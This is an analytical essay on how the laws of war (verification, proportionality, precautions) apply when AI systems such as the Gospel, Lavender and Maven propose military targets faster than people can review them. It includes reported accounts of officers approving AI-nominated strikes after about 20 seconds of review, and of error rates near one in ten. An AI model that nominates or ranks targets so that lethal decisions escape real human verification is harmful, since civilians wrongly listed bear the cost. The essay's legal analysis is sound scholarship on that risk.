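# Legal assessment of each attack when AI systems produce targets in high volume

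## The rules on attacks and the steps by which a strike is approved

International humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in armed conflict, requires those who plan or decide on an attack to verify the target, limit harm to civilians, and refrain from attacking if that harm would be excessive. Armed forces carry out these duties largely through staff work, in which analysts build a file on a target, a lawyer reads it, and a commander approves or refuses the strike. Artificial intelligence (AI) software can now propose targets faster than these people can examine them one by one. This raises the questions of whether they can still do what the law requires at that pace, and how much of the work they may do in advance or for many targets together.

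### What the law requires before a strike

Most of the rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. About 174 states had joined it when *Conflict in Gregoria and Tanaka* (Schmitt, 2024) restated the law of targeting after a workshop with military lawyers from the United States, Israel, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom. The United States and Israel have not joined, but customary law still binds them. Many of the treaty's rules on attacks count as custom, though states argue over the wording of some of them. The Protocol defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary, in offence or in defence (Article 49). How much bombing counts as one attack is disputed.

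**Distinction.** Article 48 requires the parties to a conflict to distinguish at all times between civilians and combatants and between civilian objects and military objectives, and to direct their operations only against combatants and military objectives. Article 51 forbids attacks on civilians, who lose this protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities. It also forbids indiscriminate attacks, such as those not directed at a specific military objective.

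Article 52 sets a two-part test for objects, and a target must pass both parts. The object must contribute effectively to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use. Destroying, capturing or neutralising it must also offer a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". An ammunition depot passes the first part by its nature, and an ordinary house passes it by use once fighters store rockets there. The circumstances matter to anyone working from a target list, because a house that passed the test in March may fail it in May, when the rockets have gone.

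People are harder to classify. Soldiers of a regular army are lawful targets because of their status, but members of armed groups often wear no uniform, and lawyers disagree about which members may be attacked. Schmitt reports that the United States and Israel consider every member of an organised armed group a lawful target, while the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) limits this to members with a continuous combat function. Even if everyone agreed on the facts, a bookkeeper who belongs to the group could be a target on the first view and a civilian on the second.

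The Protocol requires attackers to presume, in case of doubt, that a person is a civilian and that a house, school or place of worship is not in military use. The US presumption is looser and holds unless the available information indicates a military objective. Neither presumption requires certainty, and Schmitt finds that the degree of confidence required varies with the situation.

**Precautions.** Article 57 applies to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", so it covers staff officers as well as the commander who approves it. They must do everything feasible to verify that the objective is military and has no special protection. They must choose weapons and tactics that avoid or at least minimise civilian harm, and where two objectives offer a similar advantage, they must attack the one that endangers civilians less. They must warn the population if circumstances permit. If it becomes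 apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive, the attack must stop, so the duty to check continues after approval.

Commanders seldom see a target themselves. *The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL* (Voss, 2025) quotes the ICRC's 1987 commentators, who accepted that commanders rely on information from others and cannot know each objective personally, but still required "a serious check of its accuracy". If even slight doubt remained, commanders had to call for more information and, if necessary, fresh reconnaissance. Voss, an intelligence officer in the US Air Force Reserve, adds that collecting more may not always be feasible, but that a commander has to understand intelligence well enough to recognise when there is too little.

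The standard definition of "feasible" is practicable or practically possible in the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. Danger to the attacker's own forces and the time available both count, although lawyers disagree about whether time pressure counts when the attacker created it. The United States accepts a duty to take feasible precautions but does not regard the treaty's requirement to take "all" feasible precautions as customary law.

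Under the rule of proportionality, an attack on a lawful military objective is still unlawful if the attacker expects it to cause civilian death, injury or damage that is "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated" (Articles 51 and 57). Both the harm and the advantage are forecasts. Schmitt reads "excessive" as requiring a significant imbalance, and "concrete and direct" as excluding speculative advantages. States disagree on how far to count indirect effects, such as deaths in a hospital that loses its electricity. The text sets no numerical limit. A strike expected to kill five civilians may be lawful if it targets a headquarters directing an offensive, but unlawful if it targets one rifleman.

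An attack is usually judged by what a reasonable commander would have decided in good faith on the information reasonably available at the time, not by hindsight. Voss notes that an expert meeting on proportionality could not agree on one formula, though every proposal contained the word "reasonable", the word "honest" or both. The standard protects a commander who makes a mistake despite diligent work, but gives much less protection to one who did not make inquiries. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* holds those who carry out an engagement to the facts they had and also to "those that they should reasonably have obtained".

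**Constant care.** Article 57 opens with a broader duty to take constant care to spare civilians "in the conduct of military operations", which applies beyond individual attacks. Its content is the least settled of the four. Schmitt finds no definitive agreement on it, notes that the United States does not describe its obligations this way, and doubts that the phrase itself is customary law. On the modest reading, commanders must at least consider the danger to civilians as they plan and conduct operations. Even that could cover how a headquarters organises its targeting before anyone has picked a target.

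### A planned strike, from proposal to assessment

The treaty prescribes no procedure for any of this, but armed forces have built one, called the targeting cycle. NATO's doctrine and the US Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) both divide it into six phases, and the two versions differ little. Doctrine describes how a staff should work, so it is weak evidence of how any particular strike went. In practice, the phases overlap. Suppose an allied force is fighting an armed group that keeps rockets in a warehouse at the edge of a town.

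Before anyone considers the warehouse, the commander sets objectives and priorities. In a NATO operation, the North Atlantic Council, the alliance's political body, approves the broad categories of things the force may target. A targeting annex to the operation plan records these decisions, along with the criteria for identifying targets and the names of those who may approve them.

A subordinate command, such as the air component, then nominates the warehouse as a target and explains how destroying it would serve the commander's objectives. Intelligence staff open an electronic folder and enter basic information on what the object is, where it is, what it does, why it matters and what it looks like.

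Developing the file takes longer. Analysts add imagery, intercepted signals and reports from human sources, each with its own weakness. A photograph shows one moment and cannot show the inside of a building, and an intercepted call reveals at best what the speaker believes. Voss gives the example of a picture that might show a missile support vehicle or a large civilian van. A decision-maker should be able to learn from the finished file what the warehouse gives the enemy, what its loss would be worth, when someone last confirmed its location, how to identify it positively, what a strike would do to civilians, and how sure the analyst is of each answer and why. In NATO doctrine, intelligence staff at least one command level higher coordinate a check on the file's accuracy, and the warehouse then goes on a list of candidates. According to the doctrine, obvious military objectives can go through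 quickly, but complex targets and those close to civilian structures need more time and more intelligence collection.

A board validates the target. The commander or a delegate chairs it, with support from operations, intelligence and legal staff. The board considers whether the target serves the commander's objectives, whether engaging it would comply with the law and whether the sources are credible. If the board is satisfied, the warehouse goes on the joint target list, or on a restricted list if there are conditions, for instance on the hour of attack. Protected places such as hospitals belong on a separate no-strike list. NATO requires a legal assessment before any engagement, even when the target is already on a target list.

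Next, specialists match a weapon to the target and measure its exact coordinates, and certified analysts estimate the harm to civilians. NATO uses the US method for this estimate. The analysts consider how close the warehouse is to buildings with no military function, then vary the weapon, the angle or method of attack and the time of day to reduce the expected harm. Casualty estimates also rely on tables of population density, so their accuracy depends on whether the tables still match the town's population. The estimate goes into the folder. According to NATO's manual, it aids the commander's judgement on proportionality but cannot replace that judgement.

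The legal adviser should already be familiar with the warehouse by this point. NATO wants advisers involved from the start, and they can ask for specific intelligence if the file leaves a gap. In US forces, a staff judge advocate fills this role and advises on the law of war and the rules of engagement. In both systems the commander, not the adviser, is responsible for the decision. NATO calls for formal records of the decision-making and the legal advice, especially during target development and at approval.

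The commander approves strikes by signing the prioritised target list, which serves as a formal order to engage. If the expected civilian harm exceeds what that commander may authorise, the target goes to a higher level. When the expected harm is within that limit, the commander must still decide whether it would be excessive for this target.

Subordinate commands turn the list into orders, such as the daily tasking order for aircraft, and the unit that will carry out the attack plans the mission. Because days may have passed since the board met, the people who control the weapon and watch the target make the last check. They confirm that this is the right building and that, for example, families have not moved in. If they find that the basis for approval no longer holds, they must call off the strike.

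After the strike, intelligence staff assess the damage to the warehouse, operations staff assess how the weapon performed, and certified analysts document the harm to civilians and their property. NATO also wants a mechanism for tracking civilian casualties. The resulting reports recommend that the commander strike again or take the warehouse off the list. They are the only part of the cycle that allows anyone to compare the estimate with what happened.

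### When the target appears during operations

All of this is deliberate targeting, which deals with targets that the force knows about and plans for, while dynamic targeting deals with those that turn up too late to include in the plan. The Joint Chiefs of Staff place dynamic targeting in the current execution period, usually 24 hours, and break it into steps: find, fix, track, target and engage, with assessment afterwards. Suppose a drone crew sees men load rockets from the warehouse onto a lorry. Someone has to decide what the lorry is (find), establish exactly where it is (fix) and keep it in view (track). The "target" step covers the choice of weapon, the estimate of civilian harm, the legal advice and the approval. For the warehouse, that step took several groups of people and perhaps several meetings, but the lorry may be in a market street in ten minutes.

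Dynamic targeting follows the same steps in substance as deliberate targeting, and the same legal rules apply, but less checking is practicable. Many dynamic targets come with part of a file, since NATO assumes that they have usually had some development but missed the planning deadline. If a target is wholly unexpected, the staff must complete development, validation and prioritisation on the spot. For the most urgent class of target, under the doctrine, commanders may have to accept more risk. A force can also combine the two methods by planning a strike on a known launcher in full, leaving the time open, and carrying it out by dynamic methods when the launcher appears.

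### Where AI now enters the process

An AI decision-support system analyses data and proposes targets or actions to a person, who formally decides, unlike an autonomous weapon, which selects and engages a target without human intervention. According to *Proportionality under Pressure* (Dorsey, 2025), a policy note for an international commission on military AI, decision-support systems combine satellite images, drone footage, signals and written reports into one picture. They pick out patterns, such as enemy movements or likely high-value targets, faster than human analysts. Some also make predictions that can inform the estimate of civilian harm or the choice of how to strike.

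Software could flag the warehouse, compile much of its folder, suggest a weapon, help estimate the casualties and watch the site on the day of the strike. Dorsey describes the growing use of these systems in target development, capabilities analysis and mission execution, and lists reported use by Israel in Gaza, by both Russia and Ukraine, and by the United States against the Houthis in Yemen and the Red Sea. NATO staffs already keep their folders in a shared database and use software to estimate casualties, but a program may now also propose the target, which an analyst used to do.

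The formal steps after a target is proposed have not changed, and still include a board, an estimate, a legal adviser and a commander who signs. Dorsey thinks many people are wrong to take comfort in this and to tolerate a system's errors because a human will catch them. In Dorsey's view, recent conflicts show a risk that software will push people out of selecting and nominating targets, and that commanders will come to treat proportionality as a computation. The note also grants that the tools can help prevent violations and protect civilians. Its argument is about how people behave around the systems, which a rule requiring human approval of each strike does not settle, since a commander can sign after an hour with the folder or after a glance at the screen.

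## Whether the law requires every target to be assessed separately

A commander can approve forty strikes by signing one prioritised target list. If the law counts the strikes as one attack, the commander might claim to have met every duty with a single assessment of the list. If each strike is a separate attack, the duties apply to each one. The treaty does not define how large an attack is, but the size matters much more for proportionality than for verification.

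### How much bombing makes one attack

The definition of attacks in Article 49 of Additional Protocol I does not limit their size, duration or area, so it covers both a single bomb and a week of air raids. In *Proportionality in the Conduct of Hostilities*, a research paper for the think tank Chatham House, Gillard (2018) treats the definition as a convenient starting point that may not match customary law exactly.

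Later authorities narrowed the definition of an attack somewhat. In a judgment that the Case Matrix Network reproduces, judges of the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal relied on the ICRC's commentary to describe an attack as a specific military operation limited in time and place. Bothe, Partsch and Solf, whose commentary on the Protocols Gillard follows, describe it as the coordinated violence of one military formation in one operation, rather than every shot by every soldier. They would still count the actions of a lone sniper or a single bomber as an attack.

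Other lawyers have argued for a smaller unit or a much larger one. *The Principle of Proportionality in the Rules Governing the Conduct of Hostilities*, Gisel's report on a 2016 meeting of about twenty experts in Quebec, collects these positions. In the trial of Stanislav Galić, who commanded forces besieging Sarajevo, the prosecutors asked the judges to weigh military advantage separately for each shelling and sniping incident. The judges did this at least once, for shells that hit a crowd of about 200 people at a football tournament. The crowd included many soldiers but also numerous children, and the majority found that anyone attacking it would expect excessive civilian harm. Neuman, writing in 2004, instead measured the advantage from the whole military campaign.

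States have mostly taken a position between these. When they ratified the Protocol, ten states, including Australia, France, Germany and the United Kingdom, declared that they judge military advantage from the attack "as a whole" and not only from isolated parts of it. Gillard notes similar statements by the United States and Israel. The ICRC's 1987 commentary calls the declarations redundant, because the only sensible way to judge a concerted attack in many places is in its entirety.

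The usual illustration is from 1944, when the Allies bombed bridges, fuel dumps and airfields in the Pas de Calais so that German commanders would expect the invasion there instead of in Normandy. The damage gave the Allies some advantage, but the deception gave them far more, so assessing each raid alone would have left out most of the advantage.

These declarations concern only the military advantage in a proportionality assessment. Gillard points out that the parts of a larger attack may themselves be attacks under Article 49, and that each must then comply with the other rules, including the rule that limits attacks to military objectives. A commander therefore cannot use the phrase "as a whole" to justify verifying a list of targets collectively instead of one by one.

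Gillard decides which strikes to assess together by asking whether the advantage of one depends on the others. Destroying one anti-aircraft site may achieve little while the neighbouring sites still work, so planners should assess the strikes on all of them together. A strike whose advantage does not depend on other strikes counts as a separate attack. Planners must count harm over the same set of strikes as advantage, so a commander who counts the benefit of five linked strikes must also count the civilian deaths from all five. Adding up harm from unrelated attacks over a campaign is a separate and more contested idea.

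In a companion article, *Some Reflections on the “Incidental Harm” Side of Proportionality Assessments*, Gillard reports agreement that the unit of assessment is neither a single strike nor a whole military campaign. That slightly overstates the consensus, given Neuman's view and the argument in Galić, and an isolated strike can still be a complete attack under the dependence test. The experts in Quebec also held that an attack must remain a finite operation with defined limits. Some of them warned that if planners counted military victory itself as the advantage, it would seem to outweigh any number of civilian deaths.

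The dependence test is clear for air defences but much less so for an ordinary target list. Almost every strike contributes something to a larger operation, so a planner who wants to assess many strikes together can usually describe an operation that includes them all. Gisel records a suggestion that would limit this problem, under which the relevant advantage is what the specific attack offers, assessed in light of the attack as a whole. The wider plan could then help explain why a bridge matters, but its full value would not count as the advantage of striking each shed along the road.

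### Several objectives in one town

Article 51(5)(a) directly restricts the grouping of targets. It classifies a bombardment as indiscriminate if it treats several "clearly separated and distinct military objectives" in a city, town, village or similar concentration of civilians as a single military objective. If a barracks and an ammunition store stand 600 metres apart with flats between them, a force may be able to attack each, but it may not shell the whole area as if it were one target. Such a bombardment is unlawful even if it would be proportionate, because a separate sub-paragraph covers disproportionate attacks. The article does not specify how far apart objectives must be to count as clearly separated.

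On its wording, this rule seldom applies to a target list that software has produced in bulk and a commander has approved in one sitting. It governs how a force bombards, and a force that aims forty guided bombs at forty sets of coordinates treats them as separate targets. The rule also assumes that all the objectives are military, so it does not protect a family whose house is on the list by mistake.

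The text prohibits a kind of bombardment and does not mention the paperwork behind it. It could be read more broadly, so that staff who run one check and one casualty estimate for forty buildings are treating them as a single objective, but this reading seems strained. The rule would apply if planners found six listed houses in one residential block, with other homes between them, and flattened the block. As a list contains more addresses in one neighbourhood, planners will more often have to choose between striking houses separately and flattening the block.

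The tribunal rejected a related argument in the appeal of Dragomir Milošević, another commander in the siege of Sarajevo. According to *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026), the defence tried to justify attacks by the character of the zones where they took place. The appeal judges held that the attacker must distinguish civilians from combatants, and civilian objects from military ones, case by case.

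### Deciding status by class

A force that is not allowed to merge its targets may still want to avoid repeating the same legal reasoning for each one. *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (Wolf, 2025) distinguishes individual from collective legal qualification. Qualification is individual when a lawyer concludes that a particular bridge is a civilian object, and collective when a lawyer concludes that all active members of an armed group are lawful targets, except those who are out of the fight through wounds or surrender. Some forces already qualify people collectively when they designate members of an armed group as "declared hostile". Soldiers may then attack anyone they have positively identified as a member. Planners can also turn such classes into target categories that a commander approves in advance.

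Collective qualification determines only what kind of person or object the force may attack. Someone must then sort every potential target as a target or a non-target. Wolf identifies two choices before this sorting that can each cause mistakes. The force chooses a method, such as soldiers who meet the person, analysts who read the available data, or software that does part of the work. It also chooses the features that count as signs of membership in the class. If those features are poor, the force will attack civilians even though its lawyers were right about the class. Wolf therefore argues that the duty to take precautions applies at each of these stages.

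Approving targets as a class saves more work for some kinds of target than for others. A tank is a military objective by its nature, so once a lawyer has approved the class of enemy tanks, an analyst who recognises a tank has answered most of the legal question. A house becomes an objective only through its use, location or purpose. The class of "houses where the group stores rockets" only restates the legal test, so anyone checking whether a house belongs to it must still find out what is inside and whether destroying it would bring a definite military advantage now. Sari cites the Dutch lawyer Frits Kalshoven, who remarked that the words "in the circumstances ruling at the time" effectively prevent commanders from relying only on abstract categories.

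People in armed groups fall somewhere between the tank and the house. A lawyer can settle the status of fighters as a class, but whether bookkeepers and other support staff count as members is disputed. Two analysts may therefore agree on every fact about a person and still classify that person differently.

### Verifying each member

Sari writes mainly about autonomous weapons, but the duty to verify under Article 57 is the same for any attack. On this reading, the duty applies to the specific persons and objects that the force will strike, never to their class. Even though mobile rocket launchers are military objectives, the force would still have to verify whether a vehicle detected by a sensor is a launcher or a lorry.

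The treaty's wording supports separate assessment. Article 57 requires those who plan or decide upon an attack to verify "the objectives to be attacked", so it allows for an attack with several objectives but still requires the objectives themselves to be checked. Other provisions make it difficult to read the plural as permission to check them as a batch, because an attack must be directed at "a specific military objective", and the presumptions in case of doubt refer to a person and an object in the singular.

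Military manuals and court rulings also suggest that each target must be assessed separately. Norway's manual requires a force planning an attack on a person to locate "the right person", and Denmark's tells planners to look for anything that could clarify the nature of the individual or object. When the Yugoslavia tribunal tried Pavle Strugar for the shelling of Dubrovnik's Old Town, it rejected the defence that enemy forces might have been inside the walls. The judges looked for credible intelligence about the specific target and found none. Israel's Supreme Court, in its 2006 ruling on targeted killings, required thoroughly verified information on the identity and activity of the person concerned.

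The tribunal's cases are good authority that an attacker needs information about the target it actually strikes. They do little to establish how much checking is enough, because they arose from the shelling of cities rather than from strikes on a reviewed target list, and their outcomes did not depend on how long an analyst should spend on each file.

Sari breaks verification into four elements, and they differ in how far one piece of work can serve many targets:

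- **Gathering information.** One drone flight can photograph a whole district, so a force can share much of this work. It still needs information that bears on each building.
- **Assessing reliability.** If one informant supplied twenty addresses, an analyst can examine the informant's record once. The analyst may still find that the informant saw the rockets at one address and heard about the other nineteen.
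- **Legal characterisation.** A lawyer can decide once that a class of objects qualifies, subject to the difficulty with houses.
- **Individuation.** Someone or something must confirm that the object about to be hit is the one that the earlier work concerned. This has to happen for every target.

In NATO's procedure, individuation corresponds to positive identification just before the engagement, and Sari holds that verification is complete only then. The board that validated the target worked from a folder, perhaps weeks earlier. The Danish and Norwegian manuals state that putting a target on an approved list does not discharge the duty. The British manual requires constant review of target lists and gives the example of an enemy headquarters that stops being a military objective once the formation deploys elsewhere.

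States have disagreed about who must do the checking. At the conference that drafted the Protocol, Switzerland and Austria argued that only high levels of command could realistically be expected to take the precautions in Article 57. Switzerland withdrew a reservation to that effect in 2005. Under the British manual, responsibility extends from commanders-in-chief and their planning staff down to a single soldier who opens fire on his own initiative, and depends on whether the person has any discretion over how to carry out the attack. Sari finds that this view now prevails. On that basis, a headquarters can divide the work among many people, as long as every target is checked.

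Lawyers disagree about whether a machine may do part of the assessment. The ICRC accepts machines for technical tasks but insists that humans must determine whether an attack is lawful, including whether an object is a military objective. Sari replies that Article 57 assigns the duty to those who plan or decide on an attack but does not restrict their tools, and would allow a sufficiently capable system to perform all four elements of the assessment in some circumstances. However, where people can feasibly verify a target with more confidence than the machine, the duty to do everything feasible requires them to take part, other things being equal. Both sides would still require a force to check each target individually.

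Assessing proportionality also requires facts about the individual target. Sari argues that estimating the civilian harm or the military advantage requires knowing the target's nature, function, location and immediate surroundings. A lawyer can decide in advance that ammunition stores are lawful targets, but that decision contains no information about who lives next to a particular store.

### What the law does not fix

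Article 57 was deliberately written without a minimum time for reviewing a target or a list of steps. The ICRC told the drafting conference that it had proposed flexible wording so that each party could make the rule more precise to suit the organisation of its armed forces and the troops engaged. Afghanistan regretted that the text gave commanders in the field so little specific guidance. Under this standard, twenty seconds may be enough to confirm a tank in a column that observers have followed all day, while an hour may be too little for a house identified only by one old intelligence report. A short review is therefore evidence about whether the force did everything feasible, but it does not prove a violation by itself.

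The drafters also rejected a duty to guarantee the result. One version of the text would have required planners to "ensure" that they had duly identified their objectives as military, a requirement the United Kingdom called unrealistic. States settled on a duty of effort, so a force that attacks a building without a serious check has breached it even if the building turns out to contain rockets.

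States also disagree about how certain an attacker must be that a target is lawful. Britain's manual presumes that a person or object is protected only when there is "substantial" doubt. Norway permits an attack if the target is more likely than not to be lawful, while France and Spain require reasonable certainty. The United States requires a good-faith belief based on more than speculation. Sari thinks it is wrong to look for a single threshold, because the certainty required should vary with the military advantage and the danger of a mistake.

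The treaty does not expressly require a lawyer to clear each strike either. Article 82 of the Protocol obliges states to ensure that legal advisers are available, when necessary, to advise military commanders at the appropriate level on applying the Geneva Conventions and the Protocol, but it does not define "when necessary" or "the appropriate level". NATO's requirement for a legal assessment before any engagement comes from the alliance's own doctrine, so a force outside NATO could have a lawyer approve the method and review only the difficult cases. That arrangement would not in itself breach Article 82, but it would weaken the force's position if difficult cases looked routine on screen and never reached the lawyer.

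### Forty buildings on one night's list

Suppose an air force has forty buildings in one town on its target list for tonight. Software proposed all of them as sites that an armed group uses. Five are relay stations for the group's radio network. The network keeps working if even one station survives, and the air force wants to disable it before a ground attack at dawn. The other thirty-five are houses where fighters are believed to keep weapons. Analysts expect four civilian deaths at each relay station and none at thirty-four of the houses. They expect eight at the last house because a family lives above a cellar containing a few rifles.

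If the commander treats the forty strikes as separate attacks and assesses each alone, the relay stations probably have to come off the target list, because destroying one would kill four civilians and leave the network running. The house with the family also comes off, and the other thirty-four strikes go ahead.

If the whole list counts as one attack, the commander weighs twenty-eight expected deaths against silencing a radio network and destroying thirty-five weapons stores. That may not look excessive, at an average of 0.7 deaths per building. But the total hides the family of eight, whose house could be spared at the military disadvantage of leaving only a few rifles intact.

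Gillard's test gives a better answer than either count. The relay stations depend on one another, so the commander weighs twenty deaths against disabling the whole network, and a reasonable commander might find those deaths acceptable. Nothing suggests that the houses depend on one another or on the relays, so each needs its own assessment, and the attack on the house with the family fails its assessment. The forty buildings therefore require thirty-six proportionality assessments, one for the relay stations together and one for each house.

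A planner could object that every house is part of one operation, because the fighters would collect their weapons to resist the dawn attack. Even so, the cellar adds only a few rifles to that operation, and under the suggestion that Gisel records, the planner would still weigh this small contribution against the eight deaths. The planner would also have to consider whether using a smaller bomb, or striking when the family is out, would spare them.

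The duty to verify each target does not change with the number of targets. Even if a lawyer has approved both classes, the air force must check that each of the forty buildings belongs to one of them. Suppose a drone crew discovers that one relay station has become a clinic. Article 57 requires the air force to stop that strike. It must also reconsider the strikes on the other four relay stations, because it would now expect them to kill sixteen civilians while the remaining station kept the network working. The discovery does not affect the strikes on the thirty-four remaining houses.

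Suppose, finally, that the software has been right about nine buildings in ten. Any building on the list is then more likely than not to be a lawful target, which on its face meets Norway's threshold even if nobody has looked at the building. But about four of the forty are probably wrong, and we can't tell which from the average. The duty to do everything feasible is separate from the threshold of certainty, so if an analyst could find some of those four using yesterday's drone footage, the air force must have someone look before it attacks.

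## How software increases the supply of targets

US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in Iran in the first 24 hours of the war that began on 28 February 2026, and Israeli forces struck about 15,000 in Gaza in the first 35 days of the war that began in October 2023. Both used software that proposes targets, but these totals count the targets they struck, which can differ from the number the software proposed. A "target" can be a nomination that nobody has approved, a target that a commander has approved, or one that a force has struck. Reviewers may reject a nomination, and a force may never have an aircraft free for a target it has approved.

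### The Gospel: buildings and equipment

For years the Israeli air force could bomb Gaza faster than intelligence staff could find targets. *‘A mass assassination factory’*, a +972 Magazine investigation, is based on interviews with seven current and former members of Israeli intelligence. In it, officers recall that the air force struck 100 to 200 targets a day and ran out of targets of military value after three weeks in 2014 and ten days in 2021. In 2019, the army set up a Targets Administrative Division, with hundreds of staff, to produce targets faster with AI. One of the army's tools for this is Habsora (the Gospel in English), which it first used operationally in 2021.

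The Israel Defense Forces (IDF, 2024) describes its procedure in *The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing*, a statement it published in June 2024 and last updated in October 2026. It says the Gospel combines data from many separate datasets and suggests physical objects that are more likely to have a military link to an armed group. Under this procedure, an analyst must examine the sources behind each suggestion, consult other material where relevant, and decide whether the object meets the legal definition of a military objective. An authorised intelligence officer approves the result, and an operational commander later decides whether to strike.

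Officers who did this work describe it as faster and less thorough. One member of the division told +972 Magazine that staff prepared targets automatically from a checklist, had "no time to delve deep into the target", and felt that superiors judged them by how many they produced. Other officers said that the Gospel recommended the homes of suspected members of Hamas and Islamic Jihad as targets, and that each file gave the number of civilians a strike would probably kill. They said a person still looked at every target before an attack.

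Outsiders know little about the software. The army lists satellite images, intercepted communications, informants, captured documents and public information among its sources, but does not specify which of them the Gospel uses. Human Rights Watch (2024) thinks the Gospel probably learns from examples of known targets. After the 2021 war, the Jewish Institute for National Security of America said that the system lacked data on what harmless buildings look like, though it had data on targets, because analysts had discarded the material they examined and judged not to be a target. The institute hoped that the army had since corrected this.

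The best-known output figure comes from Aviv Kochavi, who headed the army until 2023. He told the Israeli news site Ynet that the army had at times created 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that in the 2021 war the machine produced 100 in one day. Those figures imply a 730-fold increase, but they compare what was apparently a slow period with a wartime effort by a large new division. The army struck at least 5,266 targets in the 2014 war, a list that would have taken a century to compile at 50 a year. A lecturer whom NPR interviewed in December 2023 estimated that twenty officers might produce 50 to 100 targets in 300 days, and the Gospel 200 in ten to twelve days, which would make the software 50 to 120 times as fast.

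Kochavi was counting targets generated, and put the share that the army attacked at about half.

### Lavender: people with a score

Unlike the Gospel, which suggests buildings, Lavender deals with individuals. The first public account of the system, *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), was based on the testimony of six Israeli intelligence officers who had used AI to generate targets during the war. Human Rights Watch added technical detail from a book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, and from a 2023 talk by the unit's head of AI. The talk described a tool "for finding new terrorists", which Human Rights Watch believes is Lavender or something built on the same technology.

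The process starts with surveillance data on the people of Gaza and a list of people whom the army already considers members of armed groups. An algorithm looks for what the people on the list have in common, then scores everyone else by how closely they resemble them. The book's examples of suspicious features include sharing a chat group with a suspected militant and repeatedly changing phones or addresses. The technique is called positive-unlabelled learning, because the training data contain people labelled as members and many unlabelled people, but no confirmed civilians. The lack of confirmed civilians makes it hard to measure how many civilians the algorithm would wrongly pick out.

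According to Fortune (2024), which could not verify the officers' accounts, the scores run from 1 to 100. Officers reportedly set the score above which the army could mark a person as a target. Another program, Where's Daddy?, tracked the phones of marked people and alerted operators when one of these people entered a particular place, often the family home. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the army uses a tool with this function.

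Abraham's sources put the number of people marked at up to 37,000. These were nominations, and their number depends on the threshold score, since lowering it adds names backed by weaker evidence. The number also depends on policy. +972 Magazine cites an Israeli estimate of about 30,000 Hamas members in Gaza, so one would expect a list of roughly this length once the army decides to pursue every member of two armed groups regardless of rank. The officers told Abraham that the system was wrong in about one case in ten. If that rate held across the whole list, about 3,700 people were listed wrongly, but nobody has published a test of the whole list.

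The officers also said that, early in the war, they could adopt Lavender's choices without examining the underlying intelligence, and one reported spending about 20 seconds on each target. The IDF rejects this account. It says Lavender is a general-purpose database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of operatives eligible for attack, and that a person's inclusion can never be the only basis for targeting that person. It also says its procedures require an individual assessment for each strike and do not permit strikes by category.

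In part of this dispute, the army describes what its procedures require while the officers describe what they did, so both accounts could be accurate. On other points they conflict. The army told the Guardian in April 2024 that it uses no AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether someone is one, which is hard to reconcile with the Unit 8200 talk. The IDF also now says that its tools cannot "select or generate targets on their own", but in November 2023 its spokesperson praised the Gospel for using automatic tools "to produce targets at a fast pace". The officers' account of what the software does is therefore more credible. Their account of how carefully people reviewed its output is harder to test. David Omand, a former head of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, pointed out to The National (2024) that the army had given nobody independent access to its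 systems.

### Maven: a target list with a plan attached

Project Maven began in 2017 as US software for sorting drone footage, because analysts had more video than they could watch. The company Palantir has since developed it into the Maven Smart System, which covers most of the steps between detecting a target and ordering a strike. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) draws its account of these steps largely from a talk by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer.

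Maven combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, electronic communications and other data into one picture of the battlefield. Once a commander has identified a target, the system finds the friendly unit best placed to strike it and proposes a course of action, including the direction of attack and the munitions. The commander can choose among the options by clicking on a screen. Stanley said this replaced eight or nine separate systems.

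In late 2024 the Pentagon added Claude, a large language model made by Anthropic. According to Klare, commanders can now request lists of targets, such as radar stations or missile batteries, ranked by strategic importance. After a strike, the system can review the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes. After a dispute over Anthropic's limits on military use, the Pentagon turned to other companies' models, including Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI.

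An officer using Maven may therefore see a ranked list of targets with a plan of attack for each. There is no public information on how much of the underlying evidence the officer examines or how often the language model describes or ranks a target wrongly. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance in Iran for *AI at war* (Pigman, 2026).

*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reported that about 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven in exercises, matched a targeting cell that had employed more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If the two teams' output was equal, each person using Maven handled about 100 times as many targets. The comparison concerns efficiency and does not establish that the smaller team's targets were equally well founded.

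The same corps is probably the source of a figure in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026), which refers to US ambitions of generating up to 1,000 targets an hour. Probasco describes a narrower goal of making 1,000 good decisions about targets in an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. A staff that rejected 900 nominations and approved 100 in an hour would meet that goal.

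### The pace in Iran

US officials released several totals of targets struck during the campaign. The total for the first day was 1,000 or more. DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* (2026) reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, announced on 11 March that US forces had hit over 5,500. On 8 April the White House gave a total of more than 13,000 for the first 38 days, or about 342 a day. The two later totals imply a rate of slightly under 300 a day after 11 March, a little below the 300 to 500 a day that the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, estimated for the campaign after three weeks.

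Sources disagree about the number of targets in the opening days of the strikes against Iran. Stanley said under oath that Maven had enabled US forces to use over 2,000 munitions on 2,000 distinct targets within 96 hours. The Justice Department submitted the declaration in June to defend gas turbines at an xAI data centre against an environmental lawsuit, as AFP reported in Space War's *Elon Musk's AI tool Grok was used in strikes against Iran*. A month later, Woodcock and Dorsey cited reports of about 5,000 targets in 96 hours, 2,000 of them generated by Grok.

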